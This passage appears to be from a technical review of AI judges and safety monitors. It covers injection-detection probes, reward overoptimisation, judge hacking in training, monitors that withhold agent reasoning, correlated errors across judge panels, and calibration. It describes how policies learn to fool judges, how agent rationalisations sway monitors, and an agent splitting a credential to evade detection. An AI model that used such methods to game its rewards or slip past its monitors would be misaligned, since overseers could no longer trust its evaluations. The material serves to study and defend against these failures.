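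To make the model's task easier to detect from its activations, researchers added a prompt asking it to complete the sentence "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". They recorded the activations at the end of that prompt, before the model wrote anything. A linear classifier trained on differences in these activations separated clean text from text with injected instructions with an AUC above 0.99 in six models, even for kinds of attack not in its training data. The signal weakened when the prompt said the text was an old chat session that the model should ignore. This suggests that the classifier responded partly to what the model was treating as its task, and not only to wording that looked like an instruction.

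A judge could use the same method. A program would record the judge's activations after the rubric and again after each piece of context, before the judge reads the item. The classifier should flag an email that said "give this essay full marks". It might miss an email that was merely angry, because that email adds no new task and the classifier learned only to recognise instructions.

Later work has cast doubt on near-perfect probe scores. Many probes read the activations once, without a comparison, and Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that such probes can easily learn cues other than the injection. In the usual test data, attacks tend to come at particular points in a conversation and make the text longer. A simple classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths reached an AUC of 0.91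 to 0.98. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that a probe's nearly perfect score on one kind of attack was consistent with the probe having learned what the inserted text looked like.

Kale and Vishwanath then tested probes on clean twins, which were the same moments in the same tasks without the injection. At the default threshold, standard probes in six open-weight models wrongly flagged a median of 80 per cent of the twins. They also flagged 98 per cent of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the training data cut these figures to 17 and 11 per cent. With a stricter threshold, the new probes still caught a median of 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the new probes caught only 58 per cent of attacks written as plain text, compared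 with 95 per cent for the standard probes.

Abdelnabi and colleagues' method avoids the problem of position because it compares two points in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues' design also includes an unaltered original for every altered answer. But it doesn't include similar but harmless notes, such as one saying that 87 per cent of reviewers read the response on a phone, so the predictor may have learned partly to detect any added note.

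A detector can also find an injected instruction that had no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) separately compares attacks that the model obeyed and attacks that it did not obey with the same harmless prompts. The table gives the AUC of two of the five methods tested. PIShield is a probe trained to detect that an injection is present, and Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.

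| Model and method | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-26B, PIShield | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Attention Tracker | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield was therefore worse at detecting the attacks that succeeded. The successful and failed attacks also differed in their wording, so this result doesn't prove that a shift of attention makes an attack succeed. But it suggests that a detector for judges should measure how much the verdict depends on the irrelevant text, not just whether that text is present.

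### When contamination is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if few verdicts are contaminated. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 verdicts, and irrelevant context has changed 100 of them. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, note that monitors in real use run at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. They cite a probe from McKenzie and colleagues that, at that rate, caught 43 per cent of the cases it was meant to detect in unfamiliar data. Such a probe would catch 43 of the 100 contaminated verdicts and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so about 30 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If context had changed only 10 verdicts, about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

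With an AUC of 0.82, a threshold that falsely flags 1 per cent of fair verdicts would catch only 15 of the 100 contaminated verdicts, assuming the predictor's suspicion ratings follow normal distributions with equal spread for both groups. To catch 80, the developer would need a threshold low enough to flag about 3,200 fair verdicts as well.

Better probes would help detect contaminated judgments. David and Fomin found that adding a short instruction to classify the input, just before the probe reads the activations, raised the probe's AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

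A developer can also use a weak detector to decide which items to judge again. In the example, rejudging the roughly 3,300 flagged items in clean calls would take a third as many calls as rejudging all 10,000 and would cover 80 of the 100 contaminated verdicts. The developer can replace every flagged verdict with the clean one without knowing which were contaminated. Comparing the old and new verdicts would not reliably identify them. If trivial changes flip 5 per cent of decisions, about 160 of the 3,200 fair verdicts among the flagged items would also flip, which is twice the number of contaminated verdicts there.

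## Deliberate contamination and limits on what a judge reads

When an angry email ends up in a judge's prompt by accident, a developer can reasonably ask how often such emails change a decision. That average matters much less when an attacker chooses the context for its effect. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a bad item in 1 per cent of contexts. An attacker who can try 300 independent contexts has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works, and needs only one. The developer therefore needs to know how bad the worst context within the attacker's reach is, and how many tries it takes to find it.

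Selection can favor contamination even when no one intends it. Any process that generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones also keeps some that the judge overrated, because an error in a candidate's favor raises its score just as quality does.

### Picking the best of n

Suppose a program generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Write each score as

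S = Q + C,

where Q is the response's quality and C is contamination from its context, such as its neighbours in a batch. Let both follow normal distributions with mean 0, independently of each other, with variance 1 for Q and v for C. A shift that affects all n responses equally does not change which one wins, so v covers only the differences between them.

For a response with score s, the expected quality is

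E(Q | S = s) = s / (1 + v),

and the rest of the score, vs / (1 + v), is contamination. The score therefore divides between the two in proportion to their variances, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for a reward model with random error. The highest of n scores averages m√(1 + v), where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The selected response then has, on average,

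quality = m / √(1 + v) and contamination = vm / √(1 + v).

For n = 100, m is about 2.51. With v = 0.25, the winning score averages 2.80, of which 2.24 is quality and 0.56 is contamination. A judge without contamination would have picked a response with a quality of 2.51 on average. Contamination averages zero across all responses, so an audit of a random sample would find no bias, but the winning response, the only one used, is overrated by 0.56 on average.

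*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about particular behaviours. According to the paper, best-of-n selection reweights each response in proportion to U^(n−1), where U is the response's reward quantile. With n = 100, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely as before, and one at the median is almost never selected. A behaviour can therefore spread if it is common among the highest-scoring responses, even if the judge gives it lower scores on average.

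In the normal model, more selection always improves quality, but more selection can reduce it when errors are rare and large. Suppose the judge is otherwise perfect, but one response in 1,000 contains something that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. The response the judge picks from 100 then has an average quality of about 2.3, and the one it picks from 1,000 only about 1.4, because the larger pool contains at least one such response 63 per cent of the time.

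### Training against a judge

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised responses against the smaller ones. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the responses from the original model's usual output, and α and β depend on the reward model. R peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, although the smaller model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results.

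In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons for training the reward model. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √log M rises by only 40 per cent. They conclude that optimising a reward is much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy preferences, so the simple model above is a fair first approximation.

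The damage can be much greater in reinforcement learning. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using a fixed judge's approval as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. The table shows results on held-out problems for a model with half a billion parameters over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
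|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The same recipe left accuracy at 32 per cent when the true answers supplied the reward, so the large falls came from the judges' errors and not from the training method. Since true rewards produced no gain either, the flat result under the 7B judge is not evidence against that judge. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 points from true rewards but had no detectable gain from any judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less badly.

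### Which error training finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's errors training would exploit. They listed 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer and measured two things before training: how often the model produced each kind, p, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, f. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses is

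exposure = 256pf.

Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure took over first, while f alone correctly predicted which kind would do so in only 6. In one setup, the judge accepted one kind of answer 61 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, but the first kind took over because the model produced it several times as often. When the model happens to produce an answer that the judge accepts, training makes similar answers more common, so the explanation doesn't require a plan to deceive the judge.

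Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, the only accepted response in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.47, but if seven of the eight are accepted, each gets only 0.35. A false acceptance therefore earns the largest advantage on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the models to produce these answers sometimes. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 categories, and control runs without the extra teaching showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Without such teaching, training may take a long time to produce these oddities. It could reinforce a warmer tone or a longer answer sooner, because ordinary responses already vary in both.

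### Scoring each response separately

A reward model usually scores each response in a separate calculation, so one response cannot affect the score of the next. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes that five of its nine bias tests do not apply to reward models, because those tests change the order of the responses or refer to them by label.

Scoring responses separately does not protect against a cue inside a response. The same study tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Rewriting the better of two responses in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. The tone is part of the response, so it would still be there if that response were scored separately.

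Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against judges that scored one response at a time and reasoned before scoring. The models learned to write responses that misled the judge instead of doing the task. Those responses also misled stronger judges that had not supplied the rewards. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a small Llama model won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The training judge's prompt already contained a rule meant to prevent such outputs.

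### Keeping items and cues apart

Isolation works against both deliberate and accidental contamination because a judge cannot react to text it never receives. Unlike a detector of injected instructions, it does not have to recognise the harmful passage. The simplest form is a fresh call for each item, containing only the rubric, the item and any evidence the judge needs.

Cost is the usual objection, but caching removes much of it. The provider stores its computation for the shared instructions and charges only a fraction c of the normal price to reuse it. If the instructions have S tokens and each item has L, Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item as

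cS + L for an isolated call, and S/k + L for an uncached batch of k items.

With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 200 tokens per item, c = 0.1 and batches of 25, an isolated call costs as much as 400 ordinary tokens with the cache and 2,200 without it. A batched item costs 280 without the cache and 208 with it. Caching requires the shared text to come before the item, and commercial providers cache only instructions above a minimum length, between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

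A developer who runs an open-weight judge can instead keep many items in one prompt and use an attention mask to stop the tokens of one item from attending to those of another. The mask must also cover the verdicts, because in some existing designs the text that the model writes after the items can attend to all of them, so one item can still affect the verdict on another. Each item's label and position number must also stay the same wherever the item is placed in the batch.

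Judging each item alone prevents the other items in a batch from affecting its verdict, but does not guarantee that the verdict is right. Xie and Alanwar compared isolated verdicts with the majority verdict from fifteen random batches. In four of ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict agreed with the human label on more than half of the disputed items.

The program can also leave out the author's name, the consequences of a low score and any earlier scores, all of which changed verdicts in the experiments described above. Leaving them out will not stop a judge from favouring its own style.

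### Withholding the agent's account

An agent's explanation of its actions is harder to classify, because it may reveal a harmful plan or persuade the monitor that a harmful action is fine.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model in behaviours such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that forbade them. As training went on, the model increasingly wrote reasoning that twisted the principles to fit what it did. A monitor of the same size sometimes flagged a violation when it read only the final answer, but approved the same answer when it also read the reasoning. The number of such cases rose during training, perhaps partly because violations became more common and gave the monitor more chances to be fooled. The count leaves out violations that the monitor caught only because it read the reasoning. A larger monitor,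 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was fooled in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues explain why extra text can help or hurt a monitor in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). Reading the agent's reasoning never makes an ideal monitor less accurate, since it can ignore whatever is useless. A real monitor may misread the reasoning or apply its own standard badly, for instance when a misleading rationalisation distracts it. Suppose that, among 100 harmful actions, a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 10 it would otherwise miss, but is persuaded to pass 15 it would otherwise catch. It would then catch 5 more without the reasoning. A monitor that is harder to persuade could catch more with the reasoning than without it.

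Other work shows that monitors can miss more when an agent's or model's reasoning is withheld. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) limited its monitors to the agent's actions because its reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful, but found that reasoning helped when the agent revealed its side task only there. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only the final answers detected much less than those that read the reasoning.

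### A monitor that reads only requests and actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor built on this principle. Claude Code is a coding agent that normally asks the user before it runs a command. In "auto mode", the monitor, a second model, decides whether to allow the command. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. A program first removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. The program also removes everything the agent's tools returned, because outsiders can plant instructions in web pages and files. A separate probe scans the tool output to protect the agent itself.

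In Anthropic's tests of other designs, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A monitor that saw only the commands missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The finished system blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Isolation could not prevent this error, because the monitor needs the user's messages to determine what the user wants.

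Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the monitor stopped it 89 per cent of the time. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, but the monitor's stayed flat. The testers were working in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

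Another test in the same announcement shows how hard it is to measure the worst case. None of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the company's latest models without the monitor, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. The testers had also tuned their attacks on a different model, so the result does not show how well an attacker could do after practising on this system.

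### Evidence lost through isolation

Anthropic's monitor sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction appears to the second agent's monitor as a user's request, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover and reviews the second agent's full list of actions before its results return to the first agent.

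Anthropic later improved the monitor mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Apollo Research, a safety company, had attacked the monitor with synthetic cases, and the share of these it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The added context gives the monitor evidence about the state of the system without relying on the agent's explanations, which Anthropic had kept from it.

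The greatest loss comes from judging actions one at a time. Suppose 1 agent in 100 is hostile, and a hostile agent is 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to take each of ten actions. A monitor that sees one of these actions should put the probability of hostility at about 1.5 per cent. If the actions are independent given the type of agent, all ten together are about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as likely from a hostile agent, and a monitor that sees them all should put the probability at about 37 per cent. OpenAI's agent that split a credential into fragments also took steps that looked harmless individually.

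The program running the monitor can preserve that evidence by starting a fresh call for each new action. The call includes the user's request and the complete list of actions so far, but not the agent's commentary or the monitor's earlier verdicts. The monitor can then see the pattern without reading that it approved the previous nine steps. A second call can read the agent's reasoning and raise an alarm, but it cannot cancel one. This prevents a persuasive explanation from excusing an action that already looked dangerous, though the second call will add some false alarms.

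## Combining several judges

A developer who doubts one AI judge can combine the verdicts of several. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, includes such a jury. It cites earlier work in which a mixed panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge for as little as one-seventh of the cost.

The argument for panels assumes that the judges' errors are independent, that the errors point in different directions, and that the combining rule uses both facts. If nine judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time.

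Now suppose all nine judges read the angry email before a borderline essay that deserves to pass, and the email cuts each judge's chance of passing the essay from 80 to 40 per cent. Most of the errors are now in the same direction, so they don't cancel. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges lean towards, so the panel passes the essay only 27 per cent of the time, less often than one judge would. If only some essays come with an email, the errors also aren't independent, because all nine judges get worse on the same essays.

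### The effective number of judges

Suppose each of n judges gives a score whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of k independent judges would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

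k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. As the number of judges n grows, the equivalent number of independent judges k approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

Averaging does nothing about an offset that all the judges share. If every score is half a point too low, so is the average. Such an offset doesn't show up in ρ either, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their mean. With b for the offset, the average squared error of the panel is

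b² + σ²/k.

If n judges share an offset b and each adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of their average score is b² + σ²/n. With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, this falls from 1.25 for one judge to 0.36 for nine, but it can never fall below 0.25 because averaging doesn't remove the shared offset. *LLM-FACETS* treats a wide spread between judges as a sign of a contested verdict, which is sensible, but a narrow spread doesn't show that the verdict is accurate, since the judges may share an offset.

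*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) contains a possible example of leniency shared across a panel. A panel of language models decided whether AI-written reviews had detected flaws planted in scientific papers, and one of the researchers checked 132 of the decisions on one paper. They agreed on 127. In the other five, the panel said the review had detected the flaw and the researcher said it had not. This is weak evidence, because if errors in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about 6 per cent of the time.

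### What changes between the votes

Panels can average out only the errors that differ from one vote to the next.

| What changes | What averaging reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated calls to one judge) | Random sampling | Every bias of the model, prompt and context |
| Order of the items in a batch | Effects of order and position | Effects of which items share the batch, and of batching itself |
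| Wording of the prompt | Quirks of one wording | The model's own leanings, effects of shared context |
| Model family | Leanings peculiar to one model | Leanings that models have in common, effects of shared context |

Calling the same judge repeatedly helps least, and the essay judges in Sunkavalli's study were already highly repeatable after one or two calls. Mixing model families works well against self-preference because each judge favours a different author. If one judge in twenty gives its own answers an extra point, the average score for those answers rises by only 0.05. *Language Model Council* (2024), in which 20 models judged one another, reports that pooling their verdicts reduced this bias.

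Xie and Alanwar tested how much voting improves the consistency of a single judge that grades items in batches of 25. They had each of five judges grade every batch in several orders, took its majority verdict on each item, and counted how often that verdict flipped when the item was in a different random batch. Majorities over three orders left 71 to 76 per cent of the flips that single orders produced, and five orders left 60 to 69 per cent. Nine orders left 52 to 60 per cent but required nine times as much grading as a single order.

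The formula for k explains much of this. About 17 per cent of the variance that context added came from which items shared the batch. Reordering a batch doesn't change that part, so the context errors in two orders of the same batch have a correlation of about 0.17. Nine orders are then equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.17), or 3.8, independent contexts. The number of flips falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the variance, so averaging over nine orders should leave 1/√3.8, or 51 per cent, of the flips. When Xie and Alanwar averaged the judges' probabilities over nine orders, 49 to 60 per cent remained.

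Using a new random batch for each vote also averages out the effect of the neighbours, but the majority verdict then tends towards whatever the judge usually decides in batches. The majority from fifteen random batches still differed from the judge's verdict on the item alone in 8.4 to 17.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 10.9 to 19.8 per cent for one batch. Suppose the judge passes an answer when reading it alone but passes it in only 30 per cent of batches. The verdict from a single batch will differ from the verdict on the answer alone 70 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict from fifteen batches will differ 95 per cent of the time.

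### Eight models as peer reviewers

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had panels of up to eight models from different families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as the humans' scores agreed with each other. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

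If one model is worth one human reviewer and human errors are independent, these figures imply a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the models' errors. If human errors are somewhat correlated too, as they probably are, the correlation between the models' errors must be higher. Even at 0.24 to 0.33, adding more models of the same kind could never make the panel worth more than about three to four human reviewers.

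The pooled reviews also missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. This measure leaves out problems that only the models noticed, so it doesn't show that their reviews were worse overall.

According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not agree better with human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

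Nine models then acted as adjudicators. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2 per cent of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8 per cent when they read the human reviews. The adjudicators were the same in both conditions, so changing the reviews was enough to roughly double the rate of unanimous disagreement. Part of that increase is expected, since the conference had based its decisions on the human reviews.

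Human panels have a similar problem. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study of grant review in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels. In another study, of 65 medical grant proposals, agreement between two panels was equally weak (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) whether panel members discussed the proposals or just averaged their scores.

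An attacker can also exploit a preference that the judges share. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, found excessive agreement among AI reviewers. It also reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores those reviewers gave it. Adding more judges offers little protection if the same rewriting raises every judge's score.

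### Testing whether judges fail together

Before building a panel, a developer can check whether the candidate judges make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so a panel of the most accurate judges may still share many mistakes.

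Hard questions could produce much of this agreement without any deeper connection between the models. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, developed an audit that allows for difficulty. For each pair of models, i and j, it estimates how hard a task is from d, the share of the other models that fail it. It then averages

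(1 − d)^w × (YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

over all tasks. Yᵢ is 1 if model i failed the task and 0 if it succeeded, and pᵢ is its expected failure rate at that difficulty. The weight (1 − d)^w makes easy tasks count more. If two models each fail 10 per cent of easy tasks, they should fail together on about 1 in 100. Failing together on 5 would suggest a shared weakness.

The audit also measures whether the models choose the same wrong answer more often than the appeal of that answer explains. If failing models choose three wrong options 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, two independent models that both fail will choose the same one 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A raw agreement rate of 60 per cent is less striking against that baseline.

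Kuai and colleagues found significant dependence among 18 models from six families. Models with greater dependence tended to over-endorse each other's answers as judges, with correlations of about 0.51 on one benchmark and 0.45 on another. Giving less weight to dependent judges raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote. More competent judges also received more weight, so the comparison with an unweighted majority cannot show how much of the gain came from correcting for dependence.

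Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Over 27,842 items, the models' median chance-adjusted agreement was 0.498, but after correcting for item difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. A small positive dependence remained in a separate panel of ten models. Developer names barely helped predict which models would fail together, so the number of vendors is a poor measure of how many independent judges a panel has.

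Both analyses estimate difficulty from the models' own failures. If an angry email made every model misjudge an item, the item would look hard, and the correction would remove the shared failure. Kuai and colleagues' audit would give it zero weight. The audit can find judges that are unusually alike, but finding a bias common to all of them requires trusted labels or a comparison with and without the email. The panel's accuracy depends on the raw correlation, because a majority that fails on hard items is wrong whatever the cause.

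### Averages, majorities and vetoes

An average takes into account how high or low each score is, while a majority vote counts only whether each score meets the threshold. If the threshold is 3 and three judges give an essay 1, 3 and 3, the majority passes it, but the average of 2.3 fails it. The average is better if the 1 reflects a serious fault that the other judges missed, and worse if the judge that gave it is contaminated. The average's false-alarm rate depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

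For rare faults, a developer may prefer a minority veto, which rejects an item when a few judges flag it. The table compares rules for nine monitors that each catch 25 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, assuming their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 25% | 1% |
| Any one of nine | 92% | 8.6% |
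| At least two of nine | 70% | 0.3% |
| Majority of nine | 5% | Almost none |

A majority vote of the nine monitors is much worse than one monitor at catching harm, because most monitors miss most harmful actions. But if all nine made identical errors, every rule for combining their votes would perform exactly like one monitor.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested these rules in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models, now old, judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and about 7.5 per cent of this labelled feedback was invalid. The judges typically accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback, while a veto by any four judges caught 30.9 per cent and still accepted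 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback.

In 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, the veto would catch about 23 invalid pieces and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. Independent judges would have done much better. If each caught 25 per cent of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4 per cent of the valid feedback, a four-vote veto would catch 48 per cent of the invalid feedback and wrongly reject 0.2 per cent of the valid feedback.

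The veto looked better when Jain and colleagues used it to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The error was small partly because opposite mistakes cancel. In the example, 42 wrong rejections nearly offset 52 missed faults, so the total is about right even though 94 individual verdicts are wrong. The researchers also needed labelled data to choose four votes, so a developer can't assume that four will suit another task.

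Missing or unusable verdicts also affected the majority vote. They made up 9.7 per cent of verdicts before the researchers repaired the data, when the majority's largest error was 14.8 points. The repair barely changed the veto's results, because a veto counts only explicit objections. That could be a weakness in a safety monitor, since an attacker could remove a possible objection by making a monitor return gibberish. A developer could count unusable verdicts as alarms, but this would produce more false alarms.

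A veto helps against contamination that makes judges lenient, but it makes harshness worse. If the angry email raised each of nine independent judges' chances of wrongly failing a good essay from 1 to 5 per cent, a one-vote veto would fail 37 per cent of good essays. A single very severe judge can also cause a veto to reject good work. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 per cent of them, and another did so for all 200, so giving that second model a veto would block every article.

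Pooling specific objections can work better than counting votes, because someone can check each objection. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we don't know how much work it would take to check the pooled objections.

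### What the judges should share

Dividing the evidence among the judges to keep them independent can hide patterns that are visible only when the evidence is seen together. In the earlier example of an agent that took ten mildly suspicious actions, ten monitors that saw one action each would all give low suspicion scores, and no vote among them would reveal the pattern.

If the judges discuss an item, the program should save the verdict each judge gave before the discussion. A developer can then check whether a judge changed its verdict after seeing new evidence or only after learning the majority's verdict.

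If every monitor reads the agent's explanation of its actions, a developer can't tell from their judgments whether the explanation swayed them all. The developer could instead show the explanation to a random half of the monitors for each transcript, then compare the two groups' judgments over many transcripts.

A small experiment suggests that AI systems are more likely to all fail together when they share the same bad input. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested eight AI systems on repairing corrupted records. Either all eight received the same corrupted version of a record, or each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate hardly changed, from 59.2 per cent with separate versions to 59.9 per cent with the same one, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6 to 7.0 per cent. Testing each system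 separately would not have revealed that rise. The figures are tentative because the study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect.

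## Calibrating judges against known answers

An anchor set is a set of items with trusted human scores. A developer can have an AI judge score the same items and use the differences to correct the judge.

Researchers use "calibration" for three goals. The first is to make a judge's stated confidence match how often it is right. The second is to put its scores on the same scale as human scores, so that 600 points from the judge means the same as 600 points from a teacher. The third is to correct an overall rate, such as the share of harmful actions, for the judge's known errors. A judge can meet one goal and fail the others, and contamination can undo all three.

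### Stated confidence

A judge's confidence is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Developers often repair poor calibration with Platt scaling, which replaces a stated probability s with

g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b),

where a and b are constants chosen to fit a set of labelled answers. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with b fixed at 0. If a is positive, neither method changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. A judge can therefore have a high AUROC and misleading probabilities.

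*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a formula fitted on one task works on another, using thirteen mostly small judges and eight tasks. Platt scaling fitted on a different task did harm 34 per cent of the time. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labels from the new task did harm 9 per cent of the time.

The formula can fail on a second task even when accuracy is similar on both. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the first task, 25 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. On the second task these figures are reversed, so every stated probability is off by 0.5. Yet on each task, half of all the answers are correct.

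A change of context can have the same effect as a change of task. If an angry email lowers the judge's logit by 1, a stated probability of 0.8 becomes 0.6, even though the answer is just as likely to be correct. Platt scaling could undo this with b = 1, but that would inflate the probability of every answer judged without the email.

### The many-facet Rasch model

To put judges and people on one scale, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing:

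log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a judge gives an item the mark k, so the left side measures how strongly the judge favours that mark over the one below. θ is the item's quality, which makes the higher mark more likely as it rises. α is the judge's severity. δ is the criterion's difficulty; for example, good marks may be harder to get for argument than for spelling. The threshold τ(k) measures how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k.

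On a criterion with marks 1, 2 and 3 and thresholds of −1 and 1, a judge gives the three marks with probabilities 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 when θ − α − δ is 0, for an average of 2.0. A judge one unit more severe gives them with probabilities 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, for an average of 1.6.

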